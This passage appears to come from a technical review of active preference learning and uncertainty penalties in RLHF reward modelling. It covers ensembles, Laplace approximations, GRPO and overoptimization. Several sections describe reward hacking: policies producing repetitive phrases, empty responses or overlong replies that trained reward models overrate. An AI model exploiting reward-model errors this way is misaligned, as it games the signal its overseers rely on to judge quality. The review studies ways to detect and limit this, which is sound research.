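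These are some of the best results for epistemic uncertainty because the labels came from people. But they only concern the preference model's predictions, and Melo and colleagues didn't use that model to train a policy. They also warn that their method could select nonsensical prompts for labeling if those prompts are scattered widely in the feature space.

Shen and colleagues look for variety in the differences between responses. They measure a batch by its Fisher information, Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ, where p is the predicted preference and d is the difference in features. A Laplace approximation uses the same sum. Their rule, D-optimal design, chooses the batch that maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information, which minimizes the size of the region of plausible weights.

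The determinant discourages repetition. Suppose we can collect eight labels, each for a pair that differs by 1 in either directness or drafting and has a predicted preference of 0.5. The prior puts 1 in each diagonal entry of the matrix. Using all eight labels on directness gives entries of 3 and 1, with a determinant of 3. Splitting them equally gives entries of 2 and 2, with a determinant of 4.

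The formula also shows why the rule tends to favour moderate margins. Suppose two responses differ in only one feature, and its estimated weight is 1. The margin then equals the difference in that feature.

| Margin | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

A label adds little information when the responses are nearly alike, or when they differ so much that the result is predictable. Labels are most informative at a margin of 2.4, where the predicted preference is about 0.92. If the estimated weight is 0, as for drafting in the earlier example, every pair has a predicted preference of 0.5, so larger differences are always more informative.

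Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, on two datasets, with features from three language models and a gold reward model as the annotator. In each round, they used each rule to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000. They then measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design gave better and more stable results than picking pairs at random, by smallest margin, by largest margin or by three more elaborate rules. A version of D-optimal design that also counted the information in earlier labels did about as well.

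All the rules improved when they could compare responses to different prompts, and the small-margin rule improved most. One likely reason is that two responses to different prompts can have similar scores without being near-duplicates. Comparisons across prompts also help set the prompts' relative zero points, which comparisons within a prompt leave arbitrary.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Anthropic's human comparisons of assistant responses. A rule based only on uncertainty learned slowly at first but eventually caught up. A version of D-optimal design that ignored the labels already collected fell behind. A rule that combined both signals was the most accurate.

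Another approach is to use each prompt only once. Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt and request a label for the pair whose predicted preference varies most across 100 ensemble members. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulates the annotator, and its choices include random noise.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new algorithm matched a standard method that used 200,000. But the standard method collected all its labels on responses from the untrained policy. The new algorithm updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, and changed the policy's training rule to prevent a collapse in performance. These other differences may have contributed to the tenfold saving, so we can't credit all of it to the choice of pairs.

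### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Muldrew and colleagues' combination of high entropy and large margins on newer policies with up to seven billion parameters. The policy generated new responses throughout training, and an automatic judge labelled the chosen pairs. The study measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one, and used seven general benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the policy's other abilities.

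Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random choice. Across 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random choice did better in all six combinations that used a judge from the GPT-5 family. In one of them, its win rate was 85%, against 66% for active selection.

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice, about 20 times as long. With an automatic judge, the selection step takes up most of the running time. A person would need more than an hour to compare the 64 pairs in one training batch at a minute each, so three extra minutes of computing would matter little if the selection worked.

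Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on randomly chosen comparisons, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point. In one such collapse, Gemma-2B ended up producing only empty responses, which the judge still preferred to the starting policy's more than 70% of the time.

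This benefit may depend on very few runs. The average loss of 9.6 points had a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, as would happen if one run lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection, all three on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are already informative when a capable policy writes the responses. But their result doesn't count against ensembles or Laplace approximations, because neither the policy's entropy nor a single margin measures epistemic uncertainty.

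### Wide gaps and clean labels

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares several acquisition rules on a much more varied pool of responses. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response, and the rule picks two of these responses to compare. A judge model scores both for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average score is labeled as preferred. The researchers use this dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

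The table shows improvements over the base model. The downstream score is the policy's average score on four benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 tests the reward model. The researchers treat a difference of at least 0.008 in the downstream score or 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant.

| Rule | Pair it chooses | Downstream | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
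| InfoMax | The widest interval for the preference probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best response in each of two random draws of plausible scores | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS | The best response in one random draw and the worst in another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap in quality that the intervals allow | +0.120 | +0.339 |

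InfoMax, the rule that most directly targets uncertainty, produced a significantly worse policy than random choice. Its reward model was better by 0.019, just short of the threshold.

This is a weak test of epistemic uncertainty, though, because InfoMax builds its intervals from the standard deviation of each response's score across the ensemble, which, as we saw earlier, can mostly reflect arbitrary zero points. If those make every interval about equally wide, InfoMax chooses the smallest margin. For example, if intervals extend 1 point either side of each score, the range of the preference probability is 0.76 at a margin of 0 and 0.26 at a margin of 3. The rules of Asghari and colleagues and of Melo and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare the members' preference probabilities, where any constant added to one member's scores cancels out.

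Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It is good at finding strong responses, but two strong responses often differ little in quality. The three rules designed to pick pairs with wide gaps in quality did much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's downstream advantage over random choice came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS improved scores on all four benchmarks.

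MaxMin achieves most of the same improvement without using uncertainty. The judge scores all 30 responses to each prompt, and MaxMin pairs the best with the worst. DRTS and DeltaUCB find similar pairs with only two judged responses per prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* doesn't test whether their uncertainty estimates help, which would require comparing them with a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average predictions from the ensemble.

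DRTS and DeltaUCB build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it can already write something as good as the better one.

Geng and colleagues tested this by counting bold section headings in the responses of a Llama model with three billion parameters, which averaged 5.9 per response. After they trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it averaged 81, turning almost every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average hardly changed, at 6.1. Ordinary training on the responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them.

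They then applied the idea to general training. They paired answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a version half its size, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without measuring uncertainty or buying any labels. The resulting policy matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used GPT-4o to score responses.

A wide gap helps because the label is clean. At the start of DPO, each label moves the policy towards the chosen response with a weight of 0.5. If people prefer the better response with probability p, the average push towards it is

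0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

For a true margin of 0.2 this is 0.05, and for a margin of 4 it is 0.48, nearly ten times as much. If the reward model already predicts the margin of 4 correctly, it is certain about that pair and would learn almost nothing from the label, but the pair is still good training material for the policy.

A dataset of clean labels can still be too narrow. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also tested Geng and colleagues' approach, pairing answers from a large and a small Qwen model. This produced the best policy, with a downstream improvement of 0.137, but the worst reward model, with an improvement of 0.100 on RewardBench 2. The researchers attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the data. A reward model trained only on comparisons between the same two models could learn to recognise their styles instead of judging quality.

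### Wide spreads in reinforcement learning

Wide gaps help in reinforcement learning for a related reason. Razin and colleagues proved that a narrow spread slows training, because the gradient is very small when all the likely responses have nearly the same score.

They compared reward models by how much each improved the policy in one pass through the training prompts. The variance of a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in that model's own reward and 0.83 with the increase in the gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in the gold reward, which is negative partly because they included a perfectly accurate reward model with artificially low variance. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in the gold reward, higher than either alone.

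A reward model can give a strong training signal that favors the wrong responses. In a test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise as much. The spread also doesn't matter when the policy isn't being trained. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response, however close its scores are.

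Ranking spread can therefore help identify prompts from which a policy will learn quickly. Choosing training prompts this way needs no new human labels, because the reward model has already scored the responses. But a wide spread doesn't show that people should check those scores.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study trains. Melo et al. and Shen et al. trained reward models, which need labels that correct their predictions across many kinds of response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found its largest gains in policies, which benefit from clear examples of better and worse responses. Even choosing comparisons at random worked well for reward models in that study, and the researchers conclude that variety matters more for these models than the size of the quality gap between responses.

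How much a selection rule helps also depends on the candidate pool. Melo and colleagues' pool had several pairs for every prompt, so selecting with an ensemble could waste labels on similar pairs. Asghari and colleagues used each prompt once, so the same kind of signal could work without a separate term for variety. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used responses from 30 different models, which gave it many pairs with wide gaps between responses. Oh and colleagues sampled all their responses from a single policy, which leaves less variation for a selection rule to exploit.

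Muldrew and colleagues found gains and Oh and colleagues found none, though both used entropy and large margins to choose comparisons. The number of labels may explain some of the difference. Oh and colleagues used about 10,000, while Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 and retrained the policy until it converged. In the smaller study, the advantage of choosing by margin shrank on film reviews from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768, but it grew on summaries from 1 point at 256 labels to 4 points at 512, so more labels don't always remove the benefit. The two studies also used different policies, tasks and judges.

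Label noise also affects which rule looks best. Melo and colleagues note that annotators usually agree on only 60–75% of comparisons in this kind of work. A model that judges each response separately can label a close pair the same way every time, so a small-margin rule may look better when tested with such a model than it would with human annotators.

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm uses both kinds of pair. It requests a label for the two responses the ensemble disagrees about most, and uses that label to improve the reward model. When it updates the policy, it also uses the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, with the reward model's prediction in place of a label.

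## Does penalising uncertain rewards prevent overoptimization?

A reward model will still have errors that a policy can exploit, however well developers choose the labels. In an extreme example from Yang and colleagues, who fitted a Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, a prompt asked for a company that gives back to the community. After a long run of reinforcement learning, the policy's answer consisted largely of phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored it at 7.1 and the gold reward model at −0.9. Pessimism is meant to prevent such results by lowering the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain.

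### How optimisation finds overrated responses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with six billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the gold reward. With both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose and then fell while the trained reward model's score kept rising.

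For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

gain = d(a − b·d), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 with about 150 samples and falls to 0.75 with about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold reward. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of up to four billion.

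Selection favours overrated responses because a high score can come from high quality or from a lucky error. If true rewards and errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected true reward = score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

With equal variances, a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. But Gao and colleagues point out that this alone can't explain a fall in the gold reward, because the expected true reward still rises with the score.

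The average true reward can fall as the reward model's score rises if the errors are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 99% of responses that resemble the training data and 2 for the unfamiliar 1%. Among responses that score 3, about 7% are unfamiliar, and the average true reward is 2.3. Among those that score 5, about 90% are unfamiliar, and the average true reward is 1.3.

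In this example, a familiar response with a score of 1 has an expected true reward of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an unfamiliar response with a score of 3. A penalty could rank them correctly, but only if it were larger for the unfamiliar response. If all errors had the same variance, the scores would already give the best available ranking.

### Why a penalty on the whole prompt cancels

Ranking spread is a single number per prompt, so subtracting a multiple of it from the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change the margins between responses. Best-of-N therefore returns the same response. For example, the scores 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 and −1.5 have a standard deviation of 1.22. Subtracting it from each score gives 0.78, 0.28, −0.72, −1.22 and −2.72, and the first response still scores highest.

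The optimal policy with a KL penalty doesn't change either. Its probabilities are proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), and subtracting c(x) multiplies all of these terms by e^(−c(x)/β), which cancels when we normalise the probabilities. This is true however much c(x) varies between prompts and whatever it measures, so subtracting even a perfect estimate of the reward model's average uncertainty about each prompt would not change the policy.

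The proof assumes that c(x) is fixed. If developers recompute the spread from the current policy's samples, the policy can reduce the penalty by producing responses with similar scores. Some training algorithms would reinforce this, even though it wouldn't improve the responses.

### What GRPO does with the spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their scores. In its standard form, it gives each response an advantage:

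advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers the group mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so a prompt-level penalty doesn't change the advantages here either.

Dividing by the standard deviation does have an effect, as these three groups show:

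| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0, −1.5 | 1.22 | 1.22, 0.82, 0, −0.41, −1.63 |
| 0.020, 0.015, 0.005, 0.000, −0.015 | 0.012 | 1.22, 0.82, 0, −0.41, −1.63 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

Scores of 2.0 and −1.5 imply a 0.97 probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Scores of 0.020 and −0.015 imply a probability of 0.51, but the advantages are the same. If the five responses with nearly equal scores are near-duplicates, the gaps may come from a difference as small as a comma or from chance in training, and the policy will learn from them as if they were large. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, but this matters only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

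In the last group, the response that scores 20 receives an advantage of 2, the largest possible in a group of five. It would receive the same advantage if it scored 2,000. The division therefore limits the influence of an extreme score, but training still favours that response, even if its score is an error.

Developers could instead use the spread to skip prompts or give them less weight. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by a weight w has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by w, so a small weight keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on that prompt. The equivalent in best-of-N is to draw fewer samples. This would be a sensible precaution if the spread reliably measured the reward model's uncertainty, but it wouldn't change how the responses are ranked, so an overrated response would still gain more probability than a better one with a lower score. Skipping prompts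 with wide spreads would also remove the ones the policy learns from fastest, according to Razin and colleagues.

### Penalising outliers in the group

A penalty based on each score's distance from the group mean does differ between responses. If we subtract half the distance, the best response stays first, because its lead over the mean is only halved. Subtracting half the squared distance gives our five responses adjusted scores of 0.88, 1.00, 0.50, −0.13 and −3.50, so the second-best response now ranks first.

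This rule penalises an outlier whether the response is unusually good or the reward model has scored it wrongly. Suppose a policy attempts a hard mathematics problem eight times, and the reward model gives the one correct solution a score of 4 and the seven wrong ones 0. The penalty lowers the correct solution's score to −2.13 and the wrong ones' scores to −0.13. The rule also misses errors that affect the whole group. If every sampled contract contains the same overrated clause, that clause doesn't make any of them an outlier.

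Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalise responses that are outliers relative to those from the policy before reinforcement learning. They train a reward model, InfoRM, to compress each response into a representation that keeps the information relevant to preferences. They measure how far each response's representation is from those of the original policy's responses, in standard deviations and allowing for correlations between dimensions. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were far from the original policy's responses. Penalising this distance during training increased the win rate, also judged by GPT-4.

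Comparing responses with earlier ones can reveal a flaw that has spread to the whole group. But an excellent response unlike anything the original policy produced would also be far from the earlier ones, even if human labels had covered that kind of response well.

### Penalties for individual responses

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of combining an ensemble's scores. Suppose four of five reward models give response X a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give response Y a score of 1.5.

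| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Worst case (the lowest score) | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours X, and the two pessimistic rules favour Y. However, these rules require the models to have comparable zero points. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum and the median are meaningless without them. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', its score is always the minimum, so an ensemble that takes the minimum acts as a single model.

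Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They represent what we know about a response's reward as a distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse distribution q. The adversary pays a cost that grows with the difference between them:

pessimistic reward = minimum over q of [average of r under q + β · KL(q ‖ p)]

The minimum occurs when q is proportional to p · e^(−r/β), which gives lower rewards more weight. Substituting this q gives

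pessimistic reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average in brackets is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with a multiplier of 1/(2β). A very large β penalises the adversary's changes so heavily that the general formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the formula gives the worst case.

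For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, but they note that the two could differ. Their derivation also assumes that we want to guard against the worst case. Their alternative derivation averages over the possible rewards and gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward.

The Gaussian formula can penalise far too heavily when the ensemble's scores differ widely. With β = 0.1, the general formula gives X a reward of −1.84, close to its lowest score. The sample variance of X's scores is 5, so the Gaussian formula gives 2 − 5/0.2 = −23, far below any score in the ensemble.

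In practice, developers usually choose the multiplier by experiment. Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, they combined pessimism with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula would give a multiplier of 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that choosing the multiplier freely may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

### What happens when σ is wrong

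Suppose β is 0.1, so the penalty is 5σ². Response A has a mean reward of 2.0 and a σ of 0.5, B has 1.5 and 0.2, and C, a bland but safe response, has 1.0 and 0.05. All three are equally likely under the reference policy. The last column shows which response the optimal policy favours and how often the policy produces it.

| Values of σ used | A | B | C | Favoured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | A (99%) |
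| Correct values | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.99 | B (95%) |
| A's σ understated as 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0.99 | A (99%) |
| Every σ doubled | −3.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 | C (92%) |

With the correct values of σ, the penalty rules out A without forcing the policy to choose the safest response. If the estimate of A's σ is too low, the policy produces A as often as it would with no penalty, and if A's high score is an error, the policy exploits it. Doubling every σ makes the policy too cautious, so it chooses C and gives up the likely improvement from B.

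If we multiply all three σs by the same factor, B wins only when the factor is between 0.69 and 1.63. Estimates from small ensembles are often off by more than this. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the typical error in a variance estimated from five members is about 71%. A's actual variance is 0.25, and A wins if the estimate falls below 0.14. The chance of this is about 31% if the members' scores are normally distributed and the estimates for B and C are right.

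Optimisation also selects for such mistakes. If a batch contains many uncertain responses like A, the winner will tend to have too high a mean and too low a σ.

### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models on labels from a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model. The models in each ensemble had the same training data but different random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

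With best-of-N sampling of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Both pessimistic rules prevented the gold reward from falling, while the mean did so only with clean labels. Since the mean gained about as much, much of the improvement probably came from averaging out errors rather than penalising uncertainty. Comparing each method at its own best N would be a harder test, because single models can be well past their peak at the very large N used here.

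The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. Pessimism alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without a noticeable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

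Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human labels for dialogue and summarisation. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summaries, models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning.

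Ensembles whose members had different pretraining performed better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both performed better than single models. Eisenstein and colleagues measured performance with a larger reward model and a separate language model, PaLM 2. They added PaLM 2 because the larger reward model was trained on the same human data as the ensembles and might share their errors.

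No ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Summaries became too short when the policy was trained for factual accuracy and too long when it was trained for quality. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

A simple model explains both the improvement and its limit. Suppose each ensemble member's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with variance 1. Averaging five members reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 1.01. The members' disagreement reflects only the individual part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as such an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

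In a PPO experiment by Sun and colleagues, ensembles delayed the decline in the policy's win rate without raising its peak much. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's responses against GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. With ensembles of five, it peaked after 896 steps, at 47.0% using the mean reward, 50.3% using the lowest reward and 47.8% using the variance penalty. Their PURM model, which predicts a mean and standard deviation for each reward, reached 54.7% after 960 steps.

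PURM's result is weak evidence for penalising uncertainty, because its penalty is the overlap measure described earlier, which is small for any response that scores far above the others. Penalising the standard deviation instead worked less well. A penalty multiplier of 10 worked best, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

### Laplace penalties and uncertainty about averages

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation with best-of-N sampling, using a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance raised the gold reward at large N. Ensembles also clearly beat the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to an ensemble improved results further. These results are curves of normalised gold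 reward and don't measure human preference.

The variance and standard-deviation penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. In theory, the choice can matter a lot. In the earlier example of two Welsh contracts, uncertainty about Welsh gave both scores a variance of 100, and uncertainty about drafting added 1 to the variance of one score. A variance penalty lowers that contract's reward relative to the other's by 1, whereas a standard-deviation penalty lowers it by 0.05.

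Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use last-layer features to estimate uncertainty about the policy's average reward. Their method, AdvPO, compares the policy's responses with reference responses, such as good human-written answers. If g is the difference between their average features, AdvPO maximises

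estimated average margin − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

together with the usual KL penalty. M summarises the features of the training responses, and b sets the degree of pessimism.

This is less conservative than penalising every response separately. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, with directness and drafting values of (1, 2) and (1, −2). With the earlier variances of 0.01 and 1, each score has a standard deviation of about 2. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, because the uncertainty about drafting cancels out.

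AdvPO can underestimate uncertainty, however, because M adds up the features of individual responses, while a comparison gives information only about the difference between two. If both responses in every training pair are in Welsh, AdvPO's estimate of uncertainty about the value of being in Welsh will be low, although the labels contain no information about it.

In a test with a gold reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimate rose as the trained reward model's score moved away from the gold reward. An ensemble of three smaller models tracked this gap less well, especially on summaries. The researchers then trained policies using human preference data and used both GPT-4 and human judgements to compare the responses. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, and the remainder are mostly ties.

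| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |
| Penalty on each response against ordinary PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Penalty on each response against a small ensemble's penalty | 39.5 to 31.0 | 64 to 26 |

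On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also has the reference responses, so most of the 57-point lead seems to come from those responses. The remaining 16 points, and the simple penalty's 20-point lead over ordinary PPO, are better evidence that the uncertainty estimate itself helped.

### Fewer bad runs with variance-aware PPO

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and multiply each response's KL term by the variance of its reward. This discourages large changes in the probability of responses with uncertain rewards.

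They state that the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ · e^(r/(βσ²)), but this formula can't be right in general, because it depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. With equal reference probabilities, it favours C in the example above, but subtracting 3 from every score makes it favour A. The exact solution subtracts a constant from the reward before dividing by σ², and that constant moves with the zero point. The training objective doesn't have this problem.

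They trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version. In the experiment with an ensemble of ten reward models, a larger, separate reward model supplied the gold reward. The average gold reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the variance-aware version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the variance-aware version made training more reliable, reducing the estimated risk of doing worse than the reference policy from 29% to 5%.

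Six other experiments are less informative. A language model gave each response a range of scores, training drew rewards at random from that range, and the evaluation treated its midpoint as the true reward, so the evaluation couldn't detect errors in the range. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which multiplies the KL penalty by 33. Training may have been more stable because this penalty was stronger. A control with a constant KL coefficient of the same average size would test this.

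### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar-looking responses without measuring disagreement between reward models. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used a similar error in the opposite way, as a bonus for exploring new situations.

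They tested the method by using it to choose the best of N responses to problems with known answers. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the highest percentage at any N in brackets.

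| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty only | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, the penalty almost eliminated the decline and raised the peak by about three percentage points. Learning to predict the reward model's features also worked much better than learning to predict a random network's features, which gave at most 74.9% at N = 512.

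On the other two sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best. These results show that this reward model's scores were harmful at large N and that typical responses were more often correct, but not that the penalty identified which scores to trust. The penalty also measures how familiar a response is compared with the policy's own responses, so it would not penalise a kind of response that the policy often produces but human labels never covered.

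Penalties steer the policy away from uncertain responses without resolving the uncertainty. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, propose collecting new ratings for such responses. They take the half of the policy's responses with the highest variance across a LoRA ensemble, then keep the half of those with the most influence on the policy. They have GPT-4 or people rate these responses, then retrain the ensemble on the ratings. In the example with A, B and C, the new ratings could show whether A is the best. But the variance comes from raw scores, so some of the ratings may go to prompts where the members differ only in their zero points.

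### Errors on which every model agrees

Pessimism lowers a reward only when σ is large, so it can't correct errors that all the plausible reward models make. For example, they may all favour length, or they may all fail to distinguish a sound contract from a void one because they share a language model.

More labels can make the problem worse. If annotators reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward models agree more closely as labels accumulate, and the penalty on the wrong answer shrinks towards zero.

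Experiments with a gold reward model can't reveal this failure, because they treat the gold model's preferences as the truth. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore treats overoptimization, measured against a stronger evaluator, as only one form of a broader problem. Known answers, such as those Yu and colleagues used, can reveal the failure, but most open-ended requests have no known answer.
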